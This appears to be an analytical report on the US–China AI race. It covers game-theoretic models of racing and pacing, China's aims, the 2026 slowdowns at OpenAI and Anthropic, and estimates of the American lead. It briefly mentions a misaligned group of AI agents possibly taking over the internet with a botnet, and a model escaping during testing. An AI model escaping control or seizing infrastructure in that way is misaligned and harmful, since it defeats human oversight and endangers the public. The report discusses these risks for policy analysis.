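Stafford and colleagues also find that making a technology safer can increase the overall risk of disaster. In one of their examples, with enmity at 0.3, both states always deploy the most powerful version if each attempt has less than about a 17% chance of disaster. Above about 20%, both can hold back until the laggard catches up, and then deploy only the modest version. Cutting the chance of disaster per attempt from 21% to 16% would therefore raise the overall risk. Large improvements still help, because once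 both states always deploy the most powerful version, further safety gains can't make them less cautious.

### A catastrophe that deters nobody

It seems natural to expect that a terrible enough danger would make both sides stop. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it would not. Two countries can each launch artificial general intelligence. The launch is safe with probability *s*, in which case the country that launched first gets a prize worth *V* and the other gets nothing. Otherwise both suffer a loss of *D*. Launching costs *I*. The two options are then worth:

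- **Launching first:** *sV* − (1 − *s*)*D* − *I*
- **Letting the rival launch:** −(1 − *s*)*D*

The catastrophe term is the same in both, so it cancels when a country compares them. The country launches as soon as *sV* exceeds *I*, however large *D* is.

Suppose *s* is 80%, *V* is 10, *D* is 100 and *I* is 1. Launching first is worth 8 − 20 − 1, which is −13, and letting the rival launch is worth −20. Each country therefore tries to launch first, though both would be better off if neither launched, which is worth zero. A country with no rival would wait until the prize was worth at least 26.25, but in a race it launches if the prize is worth more than 1.25. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If *D* rises to 1,000, the top of the range rises to 251.25 and the bottom stays at 1.25.

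Nuclear deterrence works differently because a country that holds its fire survives. Its payoff from waiting is then zero, so *D* no longer cancels, and the more destructive a war would be, the stronger the reason not to start one.

The result is worse still if a country thinks its rival is less careful. Tan calls the extra reason to launch the "saviour premium". It equals *D* multiplied by the difference between the two safety levels, so a larger potential catastrophe speeds up the race. If the country in the example thinks its own launch would be 80% safe and its rival's 70%, the premium is 10, and it would launch even if the prize were worth nothing.

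Tan also doubts that a smaller AI disaster would serve as a warning, because it would leave the prize as large as before. If such a disaster convinced both countries that *s* was only 50%, the threshold for launching would rise from 1.25 to just 2.

### A danger that restrains the leader

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They model two firms, though they think the results might also apply to the United States and China. At every moment, each firm chooses how fast to advance, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, representing progress in safety research and institutional readiness, rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits could happen at any time, and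 the risk stays the same or rises as the firm gets further above the threshold.

A firm's profits grow with its own capability at a rate *α* and shrink with its rival's at a smaller rate *β*. The firms can race at full speed forever, or they can pace themselves, with the leader waiting for safety and its rival to catch up before both advance along the threshold. The outcome depends on the "effective hazard", a single number for how dangerous it would be to race onward from the threshold.

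| Effective hazard | What can last |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Only racing |
| Between the two limits | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Only pacing |

With *α* at 2, *β* at 1 and *g* at 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, both firms would prefer to pace, but neither can bring this about alone. In one case that Fudenberg and Koh calculate, the rival never slows, and a leader that slows down until the rival catches up earns 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races. Above a hazard of 1, a brief slowdown leaves the leader better off even against a rival that always races. There is no danger while the leader waits at the threshold for the rival to catch up, and those safe months are worth more to the leader than the lead it gives up.

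Faster safety progress makes pacing easier. If *g* rises to 0.9, the limits fall to 0.1 and 0.2. But if capabilities are already far above the threshold, the leader keeps racing, because waiting for safety would take too long.

Pacing also depends on seeing what the other firm is doing. When new models stay hidden for a while before release, a firm can build up a lead before its rival responds. If the danger is moderate, the firms keep pacing only when this delay is short enough, but if the danger is high, they keep pacing however long it is. Visibility helps in this model because each firm can respond quickly if the other stops pacing, and the threat of that response discourages both from stopping. In the precipice model, by contrast, visibility can be harmful because it reveals that a race is close.

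### Why the two results differ

In Tan's model, the catastrophe cancels out of the decision to launch or wait only under the assumptions that the rival's launch is exactly as dangerous as one's own and that it will happen whether or not one waits.

Let *p* be the chance that the rival launches if this country holds back, and let *r* be the chance that the rival's launch is safe. If nobody launches, both countries get zero. The catastrophe then adds

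*D* × [*p*(1 − *r*) − (1 − *s*)]

to the case for launching. The bracket is zero if *p* is 1 and *r* equals *s*, which is Tan's case. It is positive if the rival is sure to launch and less safe, which gives the saviour premium. If the rival is equally safe but might hold back, the bracket is negative, and a larger catastrophe becomes a reason to wait.

In the earlier example, with both sides 80% safe, waiting is better as long as the rival's chance of launching is below 65%. If *D* rises to 1,000, that threshold rises to 96.5%. So a larger catastrophe can give a country reason to wait if it thinks its rival might wait too, but not if it is certain its rival will launch.

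Tan treats the rival's acceleration as given because the race is already under way. In a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which Tan discusses, the race has not yet begun, and mutual restraint can last if the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of being first. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) similarly models governments choosing between a complete pause and a race with a 15% risk of catastrophe. In this model, self-interest alone can favour a moratorium if an uncontrolled superintelligence would harm a country more than a safe victory would benefit it.

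In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader has another reason to wait, even if the rival never slows down. The danger comes from whichever firm is ahead, so a pause by the leader lowers it immediately and keeps it low until the other firm catches up. Tan's model has only one launch and no such period of lower danger.

Tan's assumptions best fit two nearly equal rivals making a final decision about one decisive system. Fudenberg and Koh's assumptions fit a long period of gradual improvement, which is closer to how AI has developed so far. New models have come out every few months, and none has ended the race. But Moonshot is only about three months behind, so an American pause may provide little time.

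### More competitors, and a bigger prize

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) varies the number of competitors, which neither Tan nor Fudenberg and Koh do. In its model, firms divide limited resources between speed, which raises a firm's chance of being first, and safety, which slows it down. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and the chance of catastrophe once artificial general intelligence arrives goes up. Beyond a critical market size, firms race even though they expect success to leave them worse off.

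Giving each firm more resources always brings the technology sooner, but its effect on the danger reverses at the same critical size. In this model, export controls that deprive developers of computing chips would therefore delay the technology, but could make its eventual arrival either safer or more dangerous.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure where the pressure to hurry comes from. In the model, three labs in one country choose how much of their compute to spend on making models more capable during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI and ends when AI surpasses human experts in every field. Slower development leaves more time for safety research but also means more months of living with dangerous systems.

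A lab will accept another month of delay only if the month removes enough danger. Gan measures danger as a cumulative hazard, the monthly risks added together, so that 1% a month for a year comes to 0.12, or about an 11% chance of catastrophe. The reduction that a racing lab demands for one more month is 8.3 percentage points of cumulative hazard, which has three parts:

- **Discounting, 0.25 points.** A lab prefers profits now to profits later.
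- **Shared hazard, 0.50 points.** Each of the three labs counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds.
- **The contest, 7.5 points.** Arriving earlier improves a lab's chance of taking the commercial prize from the others.

If a single rule bound all the labs, only discounting would still reduce care. No lab could gain on the others, and whoever set the rule would count all of the danger. Removing only the contest, or only the shared hazard, gives intermediate results.

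| Arrangement | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each lab counts all the danger its own research adds | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Arriving early wins no prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule binds all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap between 75% and 6%. If the shared hazard is removed first, removing the contest closes only 39% of the gap. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65%. When Gan repeats the calculation with a 25% chance of catastrophe when labs race, that average drops to 44%.

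These sizes depend heavily on the inputs. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their compute on capability research, then chose the strength of contest that would produce that figure. The 7.5 points are therefore the remainder after accounting for discounting and shared hazard, and nobody has measured them in the market. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, no strength of contest fits, because the other two pressures would already push labs past 50%. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%, although those don't assume a full-speed takeoff.

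The comparisons between arrangements are more useful than the absolute figures. If only one lab adopts the slow pace, its two rivals cut their research only from 50% to 35% of compute, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. That reduction is about a quarter of what a rule for all three labs would achieve. The risk is 53% with two racing labs and 81% with four.

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, so each lab in the model still has the same reason to hurry. The audits could lower the risk by increasing safety work, but the labs would offset part of that gain by racing faster, as competitors in the model by Stafford and colleagues use part of a safety gain to take more risk. When Gan requires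 every lab to spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5%, research rises to 75% and the risk falls to 54%. If the labs kept to a common pace, the same safety work would leave a risk of 4%.

In the model, if the labs published every capability finding immediately, they would slow down as much as under a common rule, because none could get ahead. Gan notes that in practice labs publish late and incompletely, and that their findings would also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

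### What the models assume about states

Several of the bleakest results depend on the winner taking almost all of a single prize. In Tan's example, giving the loser 40% of the prize raises the threshold for launching from 1.25 to 6.25, and an equal split removes the incentive to hurry. The AI market has so far supported many companies, including some that are months behind the best. Military advantage might be less evenly spread, particularly if the first superintelligence could stop anyone from building a second. Nobody knows whether such a system is possible, but two governments could act on the belief that it is.

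The models also give the race a clearer finish line than it has in reality. The precipice race ends with the first powerful AI, and in Gan's model the danger stops when the takeoff does, but real governments have no agreed point at which someone has won. Emery-Xu and colleagues give a reason to think that this uncertainty encourages caution. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing their results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the United States was spending heavily on the project and hiding its progress. Tan argues that a country unsure how close its rival is may instead launch early, in case it is about to lose. The two arguments are compatible, because the first concerns doubt about whether the technology will work and Tan's concerns doubt about a rival's progress.

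Finally, models of two countries treat each state as one player that chooses its own level of safety. In practice, companies make most of those choices, and they face domestic rivals and pressure from investors. A government might want more care than its companies take, or push them to move faster than they would like. Finding out how governments and companies have actually responded to each other requires evidence about their behaviour. In Gan's model, three labs reach a 75% risk without any foreign competitor, so American labs could keep cutting corners to beat one another even if China stopped competing.

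## How each country reacts to the other

Models of an AI race assume that both countries are racing, but some specialists on China doubt that its government is pursuing superintelligence. If they are right, the United States is hurrying partly in response to a rival that mostly wants something else, though its hurry could still push China to pursue superintelligence too.

### What China wants from AI

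In The Wire China in 2025, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argued that China was not racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). They reported that most of Beijing's influential policy advisers doubted AGI was close, and that China's top leaders had not made it a national target. They saw no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. The leadership mainly wanted economic growth, and hoped that widespread use of AI would help China move away from relying on cheap exports.

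China's official plans fit this description fairly well. In August 2025 the State Council, the country's cabinet, set targets under its "AI Plus" initiative for AI agents and smart devices to reach a usage rate above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. China could meet those targets with models some way behind the best.

A month earlier, the Trump administration had published an action plan titled "Winning the AI Race". *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), an article in *Foreign Affairs*, criticizes this framing of AI as a contest with one finish line and one winner. It argues that the two countries are following different paths and competing in many areas at once.

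The two presidents also talk about AI differently. Trump has posted "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", as quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. Xi Jinping, visiting Washington in September 2026, spoke of keeping AI "always under human control", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Summit speeches are weak evidence, though, and Xi has been more competitive at home. In April 2025 he told the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership, that China should develop its own advanced chips and basic software.

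People who think China is racing point to its companies. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's goal was AGI, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called superintelligence the ultimate goal. The state pays for much of the domestic chip industry, and Moonshot's best model is only months behind the American ones. No official plan aims at superintelligence, but that may matter little, because the general-purpose models that would spread AI through the economy are the same ones that might lead to it.

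Chinese labs might be spending less than American ones because they don't want to race or because they can't buy the chips. Companies such as Google and Microsoft spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, a boom with no Chinese equivalent, according to *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. In February 2025, Alibaba announced a plan to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years, which was large by Chinese standards. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his problem was the American chip embargo, not money. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in 2025 that DeepSeek might become a closer competitor if it had unlimited compute, according to analyst Paul Triolo's *A Costly Illusion of Control* in The Cairo Review.

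Both readings can be right, because one is mainly about the government and the other about the labs. The labs' aims matter more for *b*, the Chinese risk, because a company trying to build superintelligence could lose control of it whether or not the government asked for it. The government's aims matter more for how China would respond to an American sprint, since only the state could multiply the labs' resources quickly.

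The Wire China article is also more than a year old, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, which cites news from September 2026, still concludes that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

China is plainly racing in chips. American export controls gave it a strong reason to build its own industry, and the Cairo Review essay describes how Huawei is trying to rebuild the whole supply chain inside China. There may also be a race over open-weight models. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argues that a country can win either by reaching superintelligence first or by owning the models that everyone else builds on. He says China is already ahead in the second contest, citing three billion downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models in six months. A race for users may also encourage haste, but a country can win it without building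 superintelligence.

### How a mistaken belief can start a race

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh examines the belief that whoever reaches AGI first will gain a decisive and lasting advantage. He calls the story of a US–China race for that advantage a dangerous fiction because acting on it could make it true. If Washington sped up its own labs and restricted China's access to chips, Beijing might conclude that it had to catch up whatever the consequences. Washington would then see Beijing's response as proof that the race had been real all along. Triolo thinks this process has already begun.

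In April 2026 Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors followed this with *When the Chips Are Down*, about how technology companies became power brokers in the supposed race. One co-author summarised the research in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The companies and their investors spread the story of a race through newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. For example, the investor Marc Andreessen wrote in an essay against safety regulation that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance".

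Companies that want subsidies and light regulation benefit from this story, which is a good reason to check it but not a reason to think it is false.

The "missile gap" of the late 1950s shows what can happen when such a warning is wrong. The US Air Force expected hundreds of Soviet missiles, and there turned out to be four. The Air Force, which stood to gain the most from a larger missile programme, gave higher estimates than the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). John F. Kennedy used the gap against the Eisenhower administration in the 1960 election. In September 1961, after studying satellite photographs, American intelligence cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, which was still too high.

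Even after the correction, Kennedy's administration went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In October 1961 one of its officials announced that the United States was far ahead, and a year later Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba, partly, many historians think, to make up for the weakness this had exposed. The Soviet Union then built up its missile force, and by about 1970 it had more missiles than the United States, partly because of how the Americans had responded to a gap that didn't exist in 1960.

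Governments have also underestimated their rivals. In September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb, the CIA judged that the Soviets would most probably have one in mid-1953.

AI differs from both cases because outsiders can measure much of China's capability. Anyone can download Moonshot's leading model and test it, so a large error about China's released models would not last long. But the argument about a race to superintelligence depends on China's intentions and unreleased models, which are harder to observe.

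### What fear of China changes in the United States

For several years, American companies have used China to argue against regulation. According to The Wire China, they have cited China when asking for more energy infrastructure, access to copyrighted data and an end to state-level AI laws. OpenAI said that otherwise "America loses, as does the success of democratic AI".

The US government has adopted much of this reasoning. Its 2025 AI action plan called for removing rules that slow AI development, and for federal agencies to consider a state's AI regulations when deciding whether to fund it. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In the order, he described a race with adversaries and said American companies had to be free of cumbersome regulation to win it.

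Fear of China has not always decided US AI policy. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on state AI laws, although the ban's supporters had warned that differing state rules would help China. The action plan also recommended research on controlling AI and government testing of frontier models for national security risks. The White House agreed its safety accord with leading labs in September 2026, the same month Trump rejected calls to slow down. The administration seems to object mainly to measures that cause delays.

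How much an American safety rule would help China depends on whether it uses up compute or time. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that America has about ten times as much compute as China. If a rule used up 2% of American compute, America would still have 9.8 times as much. A rule that delayed each new model, such as by requiring a month's wait for an inspection, could help China more, because extra chips can't make up for the lost time.

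Some people have changed their position. In 2017 Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, warned that a US–China race could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen". Triolo complains that by 2025 Amodei had become a firm supporter of winning that race. Anthropic also argues, in its paper on AI leadership in 2028, that democracies must lead in developing and deploying AI, partly because of who would set the rules and not only because of speed.

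The labs' own safety policies also account for rivalry. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, lets the company adjust its safeguards if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has actually changed and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. In its current policy, by contrast, Anthropic doesn't promise to take the industry-wide precautions on its own.

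Two companies with a clause like OpenAI's could not drive each other's safeguards down, because each would have to keep its own stronger than the other's. But a careless company without such a clause could lead both to lower their standards. If a Chinese lab published the weights of a dangerous model, American labs could cite it as grounds for relaxing their own safeguards, even if the Chinese government had no part in the decision. A careless lab in California would give them the same grounds, since neither policy singles out China.

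### Who slowed down in 2026

Before 2026, no leading lab had publicly slowed down, so nobody could say much about how rivals would respond if one did. Two leading labs publicly slowed down for a short time that year.

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, employees of the leading American labs published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures at launch (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later 1,171, including those of OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. The signatories asked the US to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI, because "each company—and country" was under pressure not to slow down alone. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief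 executive, said his company had helped shape the wording.

In August, OpenAI paused much of its model development for two weeks to strengthen its defences, according to a Reuters summary in Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026). It paused because the Hugging Face break-in had alarmed it about its own systems, and it did so without agreement from anyone else.

In January 2026, Amodei wrote that if companies in democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, he gave two reasons for now wanting to slow down, both unrelated to any decline in the threat from China. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and the Hugging Face incident had shown him what a misaligned group of agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the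 internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

His plan had three steps:

1. Each lab gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

In the essay, Amodei committed Anthropic only to the first step, although ABC News described the essay as announcing a slowdown. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". The essay probably had almost no immediate effect on the speed of development.

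Altman agreed within a day and said OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right" (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). On 13 September Altman added that competitive pressure on the United States could not justify recklessness, and that pacing did not mean stopping. Shares in SoftBank, a major investor in OpenAI, fell 13% the next day, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *奥特曼：控制AI开发不等于停止* (2026). Some investors evidently thought a slowdown might happen.

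Trump did not want one. "Whoever wins with AI wins," he told reporters in Ireland that month, playing down the need to slow.

Chinese reactions were hostile, largely because Amodei's essay also asked Washington to tighten its restrictions on China. He wanted the United States to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access to foreign data centres. The state-backed *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (The Straits Times, 2026). Xiang Ligang, a telecoms commentator, told the same newspaper that Amodei was asking for China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

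Accounts of China's official response to Amodei's essay differ. Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026) says the commerce ministry called the essay "further proof" that the United States wanted "technological hegemony in AI". ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic CEO Criticized Over Anti-China AI Stance* (2026) instead connects the ministry's remarks to American accusations of distillation. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), says the foreign ministry rejected the essay. None of the three accounts includes a Chinese offer to slow down in return.

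That isn't surprising, because Amodei was asking China to accept both a slower race and a worse position in it. Asking for both makes sense if the United States needs a secure lead before it can safely slow down, but it gives Chinese officials little reason to help.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, when a model processes most of its training data. He wanted the time to make the model's weights harder to steal and to improve its alignment, and said that no incident had prompted the delay. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

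| Company | What it slowed | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Much of its model development | Two weeks in August 2026 |
| Anthropic | The start of pretraining for its next frontier model | At least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027 |
| Anthropic | The use of each new frontier model in research on more capable ones | 14 days per model, as a trial |

The 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, notes that Anthropic kept selling its current models throughout. The staff transfers may matter more than the delay. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models.

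Outsiders can't easily tell how much the pause set Anthropic back. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's claim that six weeks is "very substantial" when American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. But a reader replied that Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and moved its chips to the next stage of work on those models. In that case, the company would have lost little time. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic could check this by comparing its compute use with its earlier schedule.

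Amodei also wrote that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A real six-week loss would cut such a lead by 12% to 23%. If the lead is only three months, as some public benchmarks suggest, that loss would cut it nearly in half.

There is no good evidence that anyone else changed speed in response to Anthropic's training delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Nolan and Lotz, 2026) reports no matching delay at another lab. Altman's support in September came after OpenAI's pause, so it can't have caused the pause. Moonshot's release of Kimi K3.1 Pro in October shows that a leading Chinese lab was still advancing, but the model must have been in development long before Amodei's first essay, and its release doesn't show that Moonshot sped up to exploit American caution.

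The events are therefore only weak evidence so far about whether American restraint would make China less careful. Nothing in the autumn of 2026 points to a rise in Chinese risk large enough to cancel the benefit of American care, but a few weeks' delay at one company is a small test. The events do disprove the strongest form of the claim that no lab can slow down alone, because two labs did. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% after it announced its slowdown. Rumours of a breakthrough at the company that weekend may also have raised the price, but investors clearly didn't treat the delay as a disaster.

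### Whether American labs mainly race each other

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke think that the race to AGI is real but that American companies are racing one another and using China as an excuse. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also attributes the race to competition for market share and investors' money. He adds that Anthropic was winning that competition when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for it to slow down. Amodei himself blames "commercial incentives" for a race to the bottom on safety.

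Some evidence suggests that American AI companies react more to each other than to China. Google's managers declared a "code red" over ChatGPT in December 2022, when no Chinese chatbot seriously threatened the company. When Amodei defended the six-week delay, he compared it first with the few months separating American labs and only then mentioned the Chinese. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that if it paused alone, this "would change who the front-runner is". The new front-runner would almost certainly be American.

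Even Anthropic's attempts to improve standards depend on domestic rivalry. Amodei says that when recruits choose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then take more interest in it. OpenAI, for example, quickly promised to match the evaluators. But Amodei admits that a leading lab also pushes its rivals to advance their capabilities. The main complaint in Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence so that it can lead a race to be safe, and so encourages others to join both races.

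Chinese competition has some direct effect on US labs. When DeepSeek's R1 appeared in January 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman welcomed the new competitor and said the company would bring some releases forward. OpenAI released o3-mini within days, but Altman had already promised it for about then, so R1 may have affected his statements more than the company's actions.

Competition between American labs and competition with China act on different people, so I doubt that either explains everything. Competition between the labs makes each of them reluctant to slow down alone. A law could slow them all together, but China is the main reason politicians give for not passing one. Amodei's plan faces both obstacles. He needs an antitrust exemption before American labs can safely discuss a common pace, and he needs a government that thinks the country can slow down without losing too much ground to China.

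The labs' behaviour would be better evidence than their statements of whether China or domestic rivals put more pressure on them. Their statements can't show this, because a company that fears Google has a strong incentive to tell Congress that it fears China.

| What to observe | If American rivals matter most | If China matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese labs fall further behind | American labs keep the same pace | They take longer over testing |
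| A law binds all American labs to one pace | Most labs accept it | They keep pressing to go faster |
| A rival releases a strong model | Testing times shrink after American releases | They shrink after Chinese ones |
| A market bars Chinese models, such as US defence | Labs hurry there as much as elsewhere | They hurry less |

A reader of StanislavKrym's post suggested that American labs had made distillation harder, so Chinese labs were falling behind and Anthropic could wait. This explanation for Anthropic's delay fits the right-hand column. The gap of about three months between released models gives it little support, though the gap between unreleased models might be wider. Records of what managers discussed when they set a release date would be better evidence than any of these patterns. The evaluators inside the labs may see some of those records, and Anthropic has given its evaluators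 the right to publish what they find.

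## How large the American lead is and whether a lead buys safety

Estimates of the American lead over China in 2026 range from about two months to a year. The size matters because a country could stop for six months and stay ahead if its lead were a year, but not if it were two months. Much of the disagreement comes from comparing different models on different tests.

### How to measure a lead

The usual way to measure the lead is to take a model from the trailing side and find when the leading side first had one as good. Raschka did this with the Progress Index, a scale from the testing company Artificial Analysis that covers both old and new models. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 337 on it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached that level on 1 September 2026, which was 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights and 93 days before Raschka's comparison on 3 December.

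A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until the follower releases something better. It also depends on what counts as a release. The model was only 52 days behind when Moonshot began selling access to it on 23 October.

Raschka compares open-weight models with closed ones, which isn't quite the same as comparing China with the United States. One of the open models in his chart, Llama 3.1 405B, came from the American company Meta, and some Chinese models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, are closed. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper about competition with China, says Chinese labs seem to be moving towards keeping their best models private. If they are, figures for open-weight models will increasingly overstate how far behind China is.

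Unreleased models are harder to account for because rankings of public models leave them out. Anthropic, for example, gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April 2026. Chinese labs may also be withholding models, so the gap between the two countries' best internal models could be wider or narrower than the public one. The internal gap matters more for loss of control, since a model can escape during testing, before release.

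Epoch AI compares the two countries' models directly, using an index that combines many tests into one score. American models have led since 2023, with Chinese models behind by seven months on average and by between four and 14 months at different times. The newest models in the comparison came out in December 2025, so it seems to date from around then and probably doesn't include any of Moonshot's K3 models.

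Epoch's data show how rough such figures are. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 in December 2025, and OpenAI's o3 had passed that level seven and a half months earlier, in April. But the margin of error on DeepSeek's score extends from 141.0 to 147.2. A score of 147.2 would put the model about five months behind, while 141.0 would put it more than nine months behind.

### Why the tests disagree

In July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). A week later, two government testing bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found Kimi K3 well behind at hacking.

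*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests. In the first, models had to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The best models took full control of the software in 20 cases on average, while K3 did so in none. In the second, models attacked a simulated company network. K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, though it finished the whole attack in one of ten tries. The assessment was preliminary and used few tests, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

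Developers also choose which results to publish. By DeepSeek's own figures, its V4 Pro model matched American models that were about two months old. CAISI (2026) tested it in April on nine benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) and estimated that it was about eight months behind. On a mathematics contest, DeepSeek's model scored 97% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

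CAISI combined the results with a method from school examinations, which estimates the pupils' ability and the questions' difficulty together. If a model has capability *θ* and a task has difficulty *δ*, the model's chance of success is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*))

A model's chance of solving a task is one half when its capability equals the task's difficulty, and it approaches 1 as capability increases. On the scale CAISI published, every 200 points triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time.

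Public benchmarks probably make trailing developers look closer to the lead than they are, because the questions can end up in training data and developers can train their models on similar ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on the public ones and eight to ten months on the private ones. CAISI is part of the US government, which wants the US to be ahead, but it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, which limits how much that interest could have biased its findings.

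The gap in hacking ability matters more for catastrophic risk than the gap in web design. Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* made that estimate, six to seven months, in October 2026 for GLM-5.3, a Chinese model from Zhipu AI. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had put the gap at four to seven months that July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that Moonshot's October model matched an Anthropic model from June on three new simulated networks, so the gap had roughly held.

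| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Best open-weight and best public closed models, general ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, general ability, average since January | 4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, hacking | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, about the end of 2025 | Chinese and American models, general ability, average since 2023 | 7 months |
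| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the best American models, five fields | About 8 months |

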